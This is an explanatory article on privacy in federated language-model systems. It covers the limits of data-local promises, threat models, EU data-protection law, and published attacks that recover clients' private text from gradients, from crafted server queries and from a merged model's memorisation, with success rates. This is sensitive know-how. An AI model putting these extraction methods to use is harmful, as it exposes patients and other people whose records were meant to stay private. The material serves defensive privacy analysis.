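# Data-Local Privacy in Federated Language-Model Systems: What It Protects and How Generated Text Leaks Client Information

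## Federated language models and the promise that data stay local

Federated learning lets several parties, called clients, build or improve a machine-learning system together while each keeps its own data. The clients can be hospitals, banks or a million phones. A central server coordinates the work in rounds. In each round, the server sends something to the clients, each client works on it with its private data and sends back a result, and the server combines the results. The raw data, such as patient files, e-mails or source code, never leave the client.

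In the classical form of the method, the thing that travels is a model, or rather its weights, the numbers that make up a neural network. *FGRPO* (2026), which applies federated learning to models that reason in steps, gives the standard loop: every client computes a local update to the current global model, and the server aggregates the updates into the next one. The best-known recipe for the aggregation, FedAvg, is a weighted average. If client k holds nₖ training examples and finishes its local training with weights wₖ, the server sets

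w = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

where n is the total number of examples. A hospital with 8,000 records counts four times as much as one with 2,000, and the server never opens a record from either.

Federated training appeals to hospitals because a model that learned from several hospitals' files would be better than a model that learned from one. A dangerous drug interaction, for example, may appear three times in one hospital's files and never in its neighbour's. *Fed-GRPO* (2026) lists hospitals, financial firms, educational platforms and companies' coding environments as places that may each hold valuable reasoning data but cannot pool it because of privacy, ownership or regulation. Personal privacy is only one of the obstacles. *FGRPO* points out that good reasoning traces (the step-by-step text that a person or model writes on the way to an answer) often contain intellectual property that a firm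 does not want to share.

### What leaves the client

A client's outgoing message is everything it sends in a round: text, scores, weights and metadata. Federated language-model systems differ mainly in what this message contains, which matters a good deal for privacy.

Weight updates are the oldest kind of message clients send, and for language models they are large. Sending all the weights of a model with 8 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes 16 gigabytes per client per round. Most systems therefore train and send only a small add-on to a model that otherwise stays fixed, usually with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Abourayya, Kleesiek and Kamp (2026), in *Beyond Parameter Aggregation*, object that even these methods transmit large collections of weights and assume that the clients' models have aligned architectures. Two hospitals that run different companies' models, for example,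 cannot simply average their weights.

Text avoids both problems because it is small and any language model can read it. *Can Textual Gradient Work in Federated Learning?* (Minghui Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents FedTextGrad, a method in which clients share prompts. Each client tries the current prompt on its local examples, a language model writes a critique of what went wrong (the "textual gradient"), and the client uses the critique to revise the prompt. The client uploads the revised prompt, and the server merges the prompts from all clients into one. Since the revisions respond to failures on private cases, they can contain information about those cases. If the last failure concerned a child with a rare metabolic disorder, the new prompt may well contain an instruction about children with that disorder.

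Other systems send answers, including Fed-ICL, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) present in *Federated In-Context Learning*. It uses in-context learning, in which a language model answers better when its input includes a few good worked examples, with no change to its weights. Good examples are scarce, partly because privacy rules restrict sharing them. Fed-ICL keeps the examples on the clients, which use them to answer the server's questions. The server combines the answers, and the cycle repeats. In *PFedMA*, which describes a later system of the same family, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) place Fed-ICL among the frameworks that aggregate plain-text responses, and they warn that sharing raw text brings a severe risk of prompt extraction, in which someone recovers the private input from the output.

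Some systems send distilled lessons, which are further removed from the individual case. In *FederatedSkill* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the lessons are edits to a library of reusable instructions for software agents. In *Federation over Text*, agents upload summaries of their reasoning and receive a shared library of insights.

A federated system for reasoning does not have to send reasoning text to the server. In *FedCoT* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which was tested on medical reasoning benchmarks, clients generate several candidate chains of reasoning locally, a compact model selects among them, and the server receives only lightweight modules to merge. Designers who send text usually do so for good reasons of cost and compatibility, but text can expose patient information more directly. Learning about patients from a weight update requires an attack, and such attacks exist,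 but someone who has the text may only need to read it.

### One round of FERA

FERA, which Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) presented at the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM), is the clearest case to work through. It comes from largely the same group as Fed-ICL and involves no training. The server has questions but no reliable answers, and the clients hold private worked examples, each with a question, reasoning and an answer. The clients send their answers and reasoning traces to the server, which uses both.

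In an invented example, a regional health network runs the server, and three hospitals, Northgate, Eastfield and Quayside, are the clients. One of the server's queries concerns a 70-year-old woman who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and now has a bladder infection. Her doctor proposes the antibiotic co-trimoxazole, and the query is whether she can take it safely.

The server starts the round by sending the hospitals this query and its current draft of the reasoning. Suppose the draft is poor, and recommends co-trimoxazole because it is a common choice for bladder infections, with a check of her clotting at the next routine visit.

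Each hospital now uses the server's material as worked examples to refine its local data, then answers the query with its private examples in the model's input. FERA picks worked examples by maximal marginal relevance, which favours examples that resemble the question and do not duplicate one another. It measures resemblance as the cosine of the angle between two sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. When a hospital applies such a rule to its own records, the records most like the query go into the model's input. At Quayside, the closest match is the file of a 52-year-old harbour pilot who took warfarin, received co-trimoxazole, and came back five days later with internal bleeding.

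Quayside's model writes this trace: "Co-trimoxazole slows the breakdown of warfarin, so the blood becomes too thin. A harbour pilot on the same two drugs bled within five days. Choose another antibiotic." The reasoning is sound and the advice is better than the draft's, but the second sentence contains a fact about a patient.

Each client sends an uncertainty score with its trace. At every step a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the entropy of those probabilities, H = −Σ p log₂ p, measures how uncertain the model is. If it puts 97% on one token and 3% on another, the entropy is about 0.19 bits; if it splits them evenly, the entropy is 1 bit. FERA condenses these entropies into a single number per query. The server normalises the resulting weights within each query, so they reflect whether Quayside's model was more or less certain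 than Northgate's on that question, and the raw values need not be comparable across models. One COLM reviewer objected that the errors FERA most needs to catch are confident ones, which by definition have low entropy. Wang and colleagues replied that the score is a soft weight and that the server also compares the traces with one another.

That comparison is the server's main job. The server groups the responses by final answer, for example separating Northgate and Eastfield, which approve the antibiotic, from Quayside, which does not. Its own language model then summarises each group, critiques every trace against the summaries of the other groups, revises what looks unsupported, and writes a merged answer that gives more weight to the less uncertain clients. Another reviewer fairly objected to the word "self-critique" in the method's name, because the server's model does all of this and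 no client critiques itself. This matters for privacy because the server's model can do this work only with access to each trace in plain text.

Finally, the server sends the merged reasoning back to all three hospitals as context for the next round. The merged reasoning adopts Quayside's argument, as it should. If it also keeps the supporting case, Northgate and Eastfield receive information about the harbour pilot.

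Quayside never transmitted the patient's file, name or record number. But a port has few harbour pilots, and a colleague or neighbour who read the trace could work out which one takes warfarin and bled. His job is a quasi-identifier, a detail that doesn't identify anyone by itself but can in combination with others. It may also have been more likely than most details to survive the merge, because FERA gives more weight to low-entropy traces, and a trace that relies on a nearly identical past case will plausibly have low entropy. This is conjecture based on FERA's design.

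The reason to accept this traffic is that it seems to help a lot. In the main tests, the clients ran small open models (Qwen3-4B or Llama 3.1 8B) and the server ran GPT-4o-mini. During the review, Wang and colleagues added a comparison in which the server works alone, generates as many reasoning traces as FERA uses in total, and takes a majority vote. They ran both methods over five random selections of questions.

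| Benchmark | Server alone, same budget | FERA |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 88.0% | 95.1% |
| AQUA-RAT (algebra questions) | 76.9% | 84.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects) | 43.6% | 63.9% |

These figures come from sets of 70 questions. With 200 questions, FERA's own scores stayed close, at 94.3%, 84.7% and 61.4%. Because the inference budget is the same, at least part of the gain must come from what the clients send. Some of it may come from using several different models, and some presumably comes from the clients' private examples, as the system intends. The messages are useful because they carry something from the clients' data that the server lacked. In school mathematics, this is a method of solution, which nobody objects to sharing. In the hospital, the sentence that gives the useful information, that two drugs caused a bleed, also reveals which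 patient had it.

The experiments cannot show how often the two occur together in practice. A reviewer remarked that the paper's introduction mentions hospitals with proprietary clinical data, while the tests use public benchmarks. Wang and colleagues replied that the hospital was a motivating example and that their subject was collaborative reasoning in general. That is a reasonable reply about accuracy, but it does not address how much patient information a FERA round would release if the clients were hospitals.

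### What "data-local" promises

In the same reviews, a reviewer asked what guarantee readers should assume for the traces that clients transmit, and whether FERA was "only data-local". On 30 May 2026 Wang and colleagues agreed that it was, describing their setting as "data-local privacy, not a formal differential privacy guarantee". (Differential privacy is a mathematical bound on how much one person's data can change the probability of any output.) Raw client data always stay local, and clients send only traces and uncertainty signals for the server's queries. Wang and colleagues also agreed that their check for leaks, a software count of names and similar items in the traces, could miss memorised facts and private examples that a reader might reconstruct. Truly private data, they accepted, would need stronger mechanisms. When the program chairs accepted the paper in July, they still listed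 the limited privacy claim among their concerns.

So data-local means that raw client data stay with the client. It sets no limit on what the messages derived from those data reveal. The notation in PFedMA makes the gap visible. Li and colleagues write a client's response, before any privacy processing, as

r = A(q, D, X)

where A is the client's model, q the query it receives, D its private dataset and X its stored experience from earlier work. A data-local system keeps D and X off the network. But r is a function of D, and the promise does not restrict the function. A might return only "choose another antibiotic", or it might return the pilot's entire file word for word, and the protocol would look the same in both cases: a query came in, a response went out.

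It is unclear what counts as "raw" data here. If a trace copies a full sentence from a patient's file, then under the protocol no raw data have left the hospital, because no step transmits a record, but the patient would probably disagree. It seems safest to read "data-local" as a claim about which objects a system is built to send. What those objects contain is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

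Keeping data local still has benefits. The server holds no copy of the hospitals' archives, so a thief who breaks into it finds some paragraphs of reasoning and a table of scores instead of the thousands of complete files a centralised system would hold. Each hospital can also still correct or delete its records, or leave the federation. A few sentences per query almost always expose less than the database they came from, but the promise that data stay local doesn't specify how much less.

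Concerns about privacy in federated learning predate those about generated text. The 2019 survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, by Kairouz, McMahan and several dozen co-authors, warned that the baseline design, in which clients send model updates, gives no formal guarantee of privacy. The warning recurs in later work on other applications. *Co-VLA* (2026), on federated training for models that control robots, lists among its limitations that keeping data local provides no formal guarantee, because the shared updates may still reveal information about the clients.

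Summaries and abstracts tend to be less careful. FERA's one-line description on the conference site promises to combine knowledge "without sharing data or model parameters". That is true in the data-local sense, but a hospital's lawyer could easily take it to mean that no information about patients leaves the hospital. Yang and colleagues go further and write that their system "preserves privacy by construction", because clients upload only edits to their skill libraries and keep the full logs of their agents' work. The design does keep the logs local, but a language model that has just read those logs writes the edits. It is instructed to leave out task-specific values and IDs, and whether it does so has to be tested.

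## Setting out who sees what

Whether a trace identifies a patient depends partly on who reads it. Quayside's sentence about the harbour pilot who bled means almost nothing to an engineer in another country, but a nurse at Eastfield whose brother works at the port may recognise him at once. A privacy claim for a federated system therefore has to name the readers it covers. Security engineers do this in a threat model, which lists the parties that could learn private facts and what each one receives, already knows and can do.

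Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, sort these parties by their point of access. Someone with full control of a client sees every message the server sends to that client in the rounds it joins, while someone with full control of the server sees every message from every client in every round. Analysts see the trained models, and the rest of the world may be able to use the final one. Avent and colleagues also distinguish honest-but-curious clients and servers, which follow the protocol but inspect everything they receive, from malicious ones, which also tamper with the process. They warn that a system with strong guarantees against a malicious analyst may have none against a malicious server.

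This scheme was designed for systems that send model updates. In a system that sends text, the server often passes the clients' messages to another company's model, and it usually also writes the questions. A threat model for such a system has to cover both practices.

### Following one message

A practical way to find the observers is to follow one message from when a client's model writes it until the last copy is deleted, listing who could read it at each stop. Quayside's trace starts on Quayside's own machines, which may log it. The network's server receives it and stores it with the other two traces. The server then copies it into prompts for a model that another company hosts, as FERA's server did with GPT-4o-mini. Parts of it appear in the merged reasoning, which goes to the other hospitals and to the doctor who asked the question. Backups at any of these places may also hold copies.

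FERA's clients ran open models, which a hospital can run on its own hardware. If a hospital calls a hosted model instead, it sends the model's provider the worked examples, which are patient records. Raw data then leave the hospital, which breaks the data-local promise before the server has received anything.

The next step is to identify who might be at each stop. The draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, can serve as a checklist. They list, among others, rogue employees, investigative journalists, intelligence agencies, cybercriminals, and a person's partners, friends, colleagues and neighbours. Friends and neighbours seldom have access to the messages, but they often know the missing detail, such as which pilot was off work in March. The EDPB cautions against ruling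 someone out for lack of a motive, because motives change and people sometimes identify others by accident.

For each reader, the threat model then needs the exact contents of the message. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Concordia*, set a good example here. Their system is for banks and hospitals that may not export even weight updates. Each client trains on artificial records that it generates on site. It also trains a small scorer, which rates how useful an artificial record is, with the client's private validation data as the guide. Huang and colleagues write the whole message from client i in round r as

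mᵢ⁽ʳ⁾ = φᵢ⁽ʳ⁾

where φ stands for the scorer's parameters. They list what never leaves the client (records, validation data, artificial tables, generator and adapter weights) and state that they claim no formal privacy guarantee. Most of a threat model follows from this description. Even so, the equation is incomplete. The server also knows which clients took part and groups them by a task identifier. And it sends the scorers back out as a pool, so each client receives scorers that others tuned on their private data.

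### The rest of the message

Several fields besides the text can reveal client information, and designers easily forget them. Suppose Quayside removes the harbour pilot from its trace, and all three hospitals now send nearly the same advice. Northgate and Eastfield report an average entropy of 0.8 bits per token, and Quayside reports 0.2. The server's operator can guess from the lower entropy that Quayside has seen such a case before. This is weak evidence, since Quayside may simply run a more confident model, but an operator with records of a few hundred earlier rounds can compare the score with Quayside's usual one.

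Some federated systems also send rewards, which are numerical scores for answers, but FERA does not. Rewards that a client computes on private cases can be exact enough to reveal a change in a single case. A success rate over 40 cases moves in steps of 2.5 percentage points, so a rise from 95% to 97.5% after a change of prompt means a net gain of one case, and the new wording of the prompt may suggest what kind of case it was.

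File names can leak information when agents work with documents. If a trace cites "pilot_warfarin_bleed.pdf", the file name alone reveals much of the case. The model profile (the name, version and settings of the client's model) can identify a hospital even in a log with hospital names removed, if only that hospital runs that model. Timing can also leak information. A client that usually answers in three seconds and now takes twelve may have found more to read, and if clients answer only when they hold relevant cases, a missing answer suggests that the client has none.

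*Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (Chung and Badhe, 2026) recommends treating summaries, embeddings and inferred facts as private information derived from the original, though engineers might be inclined to treat them as harmless metadata. The paper is about AI assistants built into phones and computers, but the advice also applies to federated systems. It also notes that audit logs hold private data. A hospital that keeps every outgoing trace to prove that nothing leaked creates another copy of that data that someone could read.

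Some entries in a threat model will remain unknown, such as how long the model company keeps prompts. Chung and Badhe sensibly let an auditor mark a path "not applicable" only with evidence that the path is absent. If nobody knows, the entry is "undetermined". If the path leads into another party's system, the auditor can make no claim about the whole until someone has assessed that system too. Chung and Badhe also tie each result to a class of observer, so a good result against an ordinary app does not carry over to an administrator or to malware.

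The table applies all this to the warfarin query, with a hosted model on the server.

| Observer | Receives | Already knows | Reads or chooses | What data locality does not prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network staff who run the server | All three traces with their senders, scores, model profiles and times; the merged answer | Earlier rounds; the town each hospital serves | Choose queries and write drafts | Tracing the bleed to Quayside and asking more about the pilot |
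| Company that hosts the server's model | Every trace the server puts into a prompt | Public sources; the network's earlier requests | Reads | Keeping the pilot's story outside the health system |
| Northgate and Eastfield | The query and the merged reasoning | Their own patients and traces; local people | Read, and influence the merge through their own traces | Recognising the pilot, who may once have been their patient |
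| Doctor who asked | The final answer | Their own patient; local people | Chooses the question | Asking about somebody who is not their patient |
| Readers of logs | Copies of prompts, traces and error reports, perhaps weeks later | Varies; some may live in the port | Read | Coming across the story during other work |
| Outsiders after a breach | Nothing during the round; afterwards, whatever the stolen system has kept | Newspapers, social media, older leaks | Read | Combining many rounds of traces with other data |

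Observers can also pool what they know. Eastfield knows its own trace, so anything unfamiliar in the merged reasoning came from Northgate or Quayside. If staff at Northgate and Eastfield compare their traces, they know that anything unfamiliar to both came from Quayside. In a federation of three, merging therefore hides the source of a fact from one curious hospital but not from two working together. Avent and colleagues suggest stating such assumptions as numbers, such as the fraction of clients that an attacker on the server may control before the guarantee weakens.

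### A server that reads and a server that asks

In text systems, servers labeled "honest-but-curious" can differ greatly in what they are able to do. Avent and colleagues define such a server as one that can inspect all the messages it receives but cannot tamper with the training. The FERA server also writes the queries, so its operator can ask about anything without breaking the protocol.

PFedMA's formula for a client's response is r = A(q, D, X), where q is the query. A server that only reads sees r for the queries that the doctors' work produces, while a server that asks chooses q itself and uses each r to choose the next query.

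Suppose somebody at the network has heard a rumour about a certain pilot. They ask which antibiotics a 52-year-old harbour pilot on warfarin with a sore throat should avoid, given his history. At Quayside, the closest match is probably the pilot's own file. Quayside's model then answers, citing the earlier bleed as the reason for its advice. This answer strongly supports the rumour, even though every party has followed the protocol.

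An attacker could learn more by combining the answers to repeated questions. If each answer revealed one yes-or-no fact, 16 answers could distinguish 2¹⁶ = 65,536 people. Real answers are noisy and many would reveal nothing useful, so an attacker would need more than 16. But a server that sends thousands of genuine queries a month could hide a few dozen extra ones among them.

The operator can also steer the clients through the drafts it sends back, because the clients treat these drafts as worked examples and language models tend to imitate the form of their examples. A draft that supports each recommendation with a past patient's age, job and dates would plausibly lead the hospitals to include similar details about their own patients. This could happen without ill intent if one such story remains in the draft after a merge.

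FERA's benchmark tests give no evidence about a server that chooses its queries to extract client information. A threat model should record who may submit queries, how many, and whether a client can refuse one. In the hospital network, any doctor with access to the query form has some of the server's ability to query clients. If the hospitals agree on a fixed list of queries and their software rejects all others, the server can only read the responses to those queries, though its drafts would still need to be checked.

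### What keeping data local protects

Even with all these observers, data locality protects against some serious harms. Because there is no central store, a single breach is very unlikely to affect all the personal data behind a model, according to *Federated Learning* (2025), a European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) briefing written by technology staff there and at the Spanish data protection agency.

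The EDPS staff also expect that clients can better prevent unlawful reuse. An institution that holds a million patient files can later find new uses for them, and so can whoever acquires the institution. The network can reuse only what it has received, and to get more it has to send another query, which the hospitals can log. How much data the network receives depends on the number of queries and on who chooses them.

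The client also keeps control over access and deletion, within limits. Quayside can delete the pilot's file today, but not the sentence about him that the server, the model company and two other hospitals may have in their logs. Deletion inside the hospital can also be incomplete. *Beyond Output Filtering* (Culatana and Li, 2026) examined vector indexes, the search structures that many systems use to find texts with similar embeddings. These indexes often remove a deleted entry from the search results but still use it in the search's calculations. Culatana and Li tested the software library Faiss with 70% of the entries deleted. With its built-in filter, Faiss made 1,535,152 distance calculations, the same number as without the filter, and it scored a deleted entry in all 100 searches they audited. No deleted entry appeared in the results, so the server in a federated system could not detect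 the exposure. Only someone who can observe the search itself, such as an auditor or a reader of the hospital's own telemetry, could see it. FERA's clients select examples by comparing embeddings, so a hospital that builds such a system should check how its index deletes entries.

One advantage of sharing text instead of weights is that people can read the message before it is sent. Nobody can find a harbour pilot by looking through gigabytes of weights, but a nurse at Quayside could spot him in a trace in seconds, probably more reliably than a reviewer elsewhere, because she knows how few pilots the port has. However, a hospital with 200 queries a day and three rounds per query sends 600 traces a day, and at 20 seconds each, a reviewer would need three hours and twenty minutes to read them. Reading the traces also leaves the scores and the timing unchecked.

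Chung and Badhe explain why these benefits are not enough to ensure privacy. They argue that local processing "answers only where computation occurs". An assistant that runs entirely on a phone can still combine a calendar entry with an e-mail, infer something found in neither, keep the inference, and later include it in a message to somebody else. Quayside's model likewise passes on private information when it turns a patient's file into a line of advice. They add that drawing a narrower boundary around the assessed component does not improve the result for the whole workflow. For instance, if a network certifies only the link between hospital and server, the server's calls to an outside model remain unassessed.

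Their evidence is limited. Both work at Google, and they applied their method to public documents about four features from Apple, Google and Microsoft, without testing any devices. They could not determine from the documents, for any of the four, whether the feature properly controls and discloses its use of tools and remote services. Their main argument does not depend on those findings, though, and a defender of data locality could probably answer it only by making a narrower claim.

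### Whether a trace is personal data

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies if a message counts as personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. The GDPR doesn't forbid the transfer, but the hospitals need a legal basis for it, and health data also require an exemption.

EDPS staff warn against assuming that the data exchanged in federated learning are anonymous. They want each data controller, the party that decides why and how personal data are used, to assess case by case, when the system is first designed, whether information about an individual in the training data "can be extracted from the information exchanged among the devices". Their briefing, which is not official EDPS policy, deals with weights and gradients. They also say that rebuilding training data from such updates is complicated and works for only a fraction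 of the data, but that reassurance doesn't extend to generated text.

In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024), the EDPB takes a similar view of finished models and rejects the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. To call one anonymous, a developer has to show it is very unlikely that anyone could extract training subjects' personal data from the model or obtain it through queries, intentionally or not. The assessment has to include unintended third parties who get hold of the model, and regulators may expect tougher testing for a public model than for one that only employees can use. The opinion covers models trained on personal data, so it applies to a federated system that trains one. FERA doesn't train a model, but outsiders can also query a client's model that has patient records in its input, so the query test seems fair to borrow.

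In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered a question that matters more for traces, namely whether the same data can be personal for the sender and anonymous for the recipient. EDPS v SRB arose from the collapse of a Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors and passed some to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of names. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) holds that such data need not be personal data "in all cases and for every person", and may be anonymous for a recipient who cannot identify anyone. But the court judged the SRB's duty to inform people about recipients from the SRB's own viewpoint at the time of collection, so Deloitte's ability to identify people did not affect that duty.

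The ruling concerned the data protection law for EU institutions, but the EDPB builds on it in its 2026 guidelines for the GDPR. Quayside can identify its own patients, so it probably has to tell them that information from their files may go to the network, even if the network could never identify the patient behind a trace.

Under the guidelines, whether the network holds personal data depends largely on its role. The EDPB gives the example of a hospital that sends excerpts of patient records to an independent research institute. The excerpts identify nobody by themselves, and the institute decides what to do with them, so the assessment is based on what the institute could find out. If a recipient only works on the sender's behalf, however, the sender's knowledge counts for both. A network that runs the server on the hospitals' instructions would therefore hold personal data as soon as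 it received the trace about the pilot, because Quayside knows who he is.

Even a network that pursues its own questions may be handling personal data, because FERA sends merged reasoning back to the hospitals. Under the guidelines, if a party is reasonably likely to pass data on, and nobody can rule out that the recipient could identify the person by reasonable means, the data are personal for that transfer and indirectly for the party making it. If the merged reasoning still mentions the pilot, and Eastfield could recognise him, the network is handling personal data whether or not its own staff could identify him.

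A contract in which the hospitals promise not to identify anyone would help only a little. The EDPB does not treat a contractual ban as equivalent to a legal one and accepts contracts only as a complement to technical measures. It also holds that if one of the ten thousand traces in a log identifies a patient, the whole log counts as containing personal data, unless the network handles the parts separately.

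All this could still change, because the guidelines are a draft and the EU has been debating a revision of the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The public consultation on the guidelines ran until 30 October 2026. The law firm Stephenson Harwood reports in *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* that the proposed revision would write parts of the SRB ruling into the definition of personal data, and that the EDPB opposed this. Another firm, SKW Schwarz, described the talks as still under way in July 2026. A definition that depends more on the recipient could make it easier for a server's operator to argue that traces are anonymous in its hands, but it would not change what a nurse at Eastfield can work out.

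The EDPB guidelines include a test that is useful even if the definition changes. To find out whether a conclusion about a person comes from that person's data, the EDPB suggests producing the output twice, once from the full dataset and once from a copy without the person's records, and checking whether the conclusion follows from both. Quayside could do this with the pilot's file. If a warning that co-trimoxazole and warfarin together can cause bleeding appears in both traces, it is general medical knowledge. If only the trace from the full dataset mentions a pilot who bled within five days, that sentence came from his file.

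## What shared model weights reveal

Federated systems that send only numbers also keep their data local, but researchers have repeatedly recovered private data from them. According to *SOMP* (2026), work from 2019 showed that an honest-but-curious server could rebuild a client's training data from the updates it received. Text was harder to recover than images, but by 2026 attackers could extract whole sentences, in one case from an average of several clients' updates. A client can also obtain details from other clients' records by querying the merged model, without access to individual updates.

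### How text gets into an update

Suppose Quayside, instead of sending reasoning traces, helps train a shared model on its patient files. Given "the harbour pilot bled within five", the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures how badly it predicted the actual next token, "days". Quayside's software then computes the gradient, which lists how a small change in each weight would change the loss, and shifts the weights to lower the loss. The server knows the weights from before the training, so anything new in the update comes from Quayside's text.

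Part of a model update is easy to decode. A language model has a table with one row of numbers for each token it can read. In models that use a separate table for their predictions, only the rows for tokens in the training text have a non-zero gradient, so the row for "warfarin" changes only if somebody's text contained "warfarin". With such a model, *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) identified 866 of the 921 tokens behind a combined update from four clients, with no false positives.

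A list of tokens has no word order, but other layers help to supply it. Let Z be a matrix with one row of d numbers for each of the T tokens in a batch (the group of texts that a client processes at once), and let W be a weight matrix that turns Z into Q = ZW. Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, start from this relation, where L is the loss:

∂L/∂W = Zᵀ · ∂L/∂Q

Each column of the gradient is therefore a weighted sum of the rows of Z. If T is 16 and d is 768, all the columns lie in a subspace of at most 16 dimensions within the full 768-dimensional space. The real tokens' vectors normally lie in that subspace and other tokens' vectors almost never do, so an attacker can test guesses. In models that read from left to right, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the attacker can confirm a sentence word by word. The test loses power as T approaches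 d, because the subspace then fills the whole space.

### Recovering sentences from updates

*TIGER* (Kalikman et al.) assumes an honest-but-curious server that sees one client's gradient and knows how many texts the batch contains and how long they are. It attacks Gemma-3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, using Wikipedia passages of 16 tokens each. It also tests gradients with random noise added, a common defence. The table gives the token overlap between the original and reconstructed texts.

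| Texts in the batch | No noise | Noise of 0.0001 | Noise of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8% | 94.1% | 71.1% |
| 2 | 98.9% | 49.6% | 38.1% |
| 4 | 99.1% | 42.2% | 27.8% |
| 8 | 92.2% | 27.8% | 19.4% |

DAGER, an attack from 2024, recovered nothing from the noisy gradients, so a designer who had tested only against it would have concluded that a little noise was enough. Still, noise and larger batches together work fairly well, and some of the remaining 19% is probably common words such as "the". The client could also add more noise, since the model's accuracy on a question-answering test barely fell until the noise exceeded 0.01, ten times the highest level in the table.

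A server that cheats can recover text from much larger batches. In *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports*, Parampottupadam, Martínez and colleagues (2026) studied a server that adds a small component to the model before sending it out, so that different texts leave separate marks in the gradient. Six simulated clients trained a 13.4-million-parameter model on 32-token pieces of de-identified hospital reports, in batches of 64 to 256. The server recovered 31% to 44% of the pieces exactly. Parampottupadam and colleagues call this an upper bound because the clients used no defences. The extra component enlarged the model by about 1.4%, which a client could notice by comparing the model with a published reference.

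In membership inference, an attacker who already has a document tries to find out whether a hospital trained on it. The geometry described above makes this easier than reconstruction. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models*, checked whether a text's internal vector lay in the slice that a client's gradient defines. Using gradients from a single round, an honest-but-curious server could do this with nearly 100% accuracy in most tests, on models of up to 14 billion parameters. The attack also works when clients train only small add-ons such as LoRA. The attacker needs the exact text, so a leaked copy of a pilot's discharge letter might be enough, but a rumour about him would not.

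In all these attacks the server sees each client's update separately. Other clients normally see only the average, which many designers took to be safe. Shrikanth and colleagues showed that it isn't always. Their attacker is an honest-but-curious client, which receives the shared model before and after each round and can therefore calculate the average gradient G. If c clients took part, it can remove its own contribution:

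R = (c·G − G_own) / (c − 1)

In a federation of three, Northgate would be left with R, the average of Eastfield's and Quayside's gradients. The attack generates candidate sentences and keeps those whose gradients fit R. It then subtracts those gradients from R and searches the remainder for more sentences, which become easier to find after each subtraction.

In the main test, four other clients each trained the 160-million-parameter model Pythia-160M on 32 short pieces of film reviews. The average covered 2,048 tokens, well above the model's d of 768, and the simple slice test fails in that range. The first pass recovered 51 of the 128 pieces exactly, and seven more passes recovered another 49, with no false results. Three earlier attacks, including *SOMP*, which was built for large batches, recovered no piece exactly in any configuration that Shrikanth and colleagues tried.

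However, the full attack works only on one family of model designs, and it assumes that clients train all the weights, while most federated systems for language models train an add-on. Recovery fell to between 41% and 43% when the update averaged 512 sentences of eight tokens, and approached zero for much larger averages. Every level of added noise that Shrikanth and colleagues tested reduced recovery to zero. A hospital that uses thousands of long documents per round to train an add-on probably has little to fear from this attack, but averaging doesn't guarantee privacy.

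### What the merged model remembers

Even without access to another client's update, a client can prompt the shared model it receives. Training raises the probability of each token in a record given the tokens before it. From ordinary sentences, the model mostly learns general patterns of language, but those patterns don't predict a particular phone number, so the model can learn the number only by memorising it. Averaging the weights with those of other clients weakens this memorisation but doesn't necessarily remove it.

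*Exploring Cross-Client Memorization of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes two ways a model can reveal memorised training data. In intra-client memorisation, the model completes a client's record when given its opening. In inter-client memorisation, text from one client's data leads the model to produce text from another's. Intra-client memorisation is dangerous when outsiders know the openings, as they may with standard letters and forms.

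Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?*, mainly tested the intra-client kind. Four clients trained Llama models with 1 to 13 billion parameters for 60 rounds on e-mails from the energy company Enron, using each e-mail only once. A malicious client then gave the merged model the first 80% of other clients' e-mails and had it write the endings. For the 8-billion-parameter model, Guo and colleagues manually checked the best 30% of the results. The model had reproduced 44 of the 118 personal details in the true endings, such as names, phone numbers and dates. After the third round, it had reproduced 14 of 84.

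The 37% rate comes from the best results, so it doesn't apply to e-mails in general. In the last ten rounds, the same model reproduced only 1.5% of all tested endings almost perfectly. The Enron e-mails have also been public for two decades, and the opening of an e-mail often contains the names that recur at its end, so the model may have produced some of the 44 details without learning them from the federated training. Comparisons between models and between attacks are more informative. Leakage grew with model size, and for the 8-billion-parameter model it rose by a further 13.4% when the attacker compared the models from successive rounds and favoured tokens that had just become more probable.

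Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Yet Effective*, gave the attacker less help. Five clients used LoRA to train models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on Chinese legal documents for ten rounds. The attacker was an honest-but-curious client that knew nothing of the victim's documents. It prompted the merged model with passages from its own documents, trying to extract 8,870 personal items that only the victim held. With about 71,000 passages and 15 outputs for each, Qwen1-8B produced 2,034 of these items, or 23%. With 3 million passages and some extra training on the attacker's own data, the figure rose to 56.6%.

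That last number took about 45 million outputs, roughly 9,000 for each correct item, and an attacker without the answer key couldn't tell which were correct. Many of the items were names, addresses and birthdays, which a model can sometimes produce by chance. Hu and colleagues also ran the same kind of attack on the original model, before any federated training. In one comparison, the trained model produced 2,483 of the victim's items and the original model produced 2,319, with 1,801 in common, so only 682 were new and 518 had disappeared. When Hu and colleagues masked the labelled personal items in the training data and repeated the training, the attack still recovered 2,017 items, compared with 2,034 without masking.

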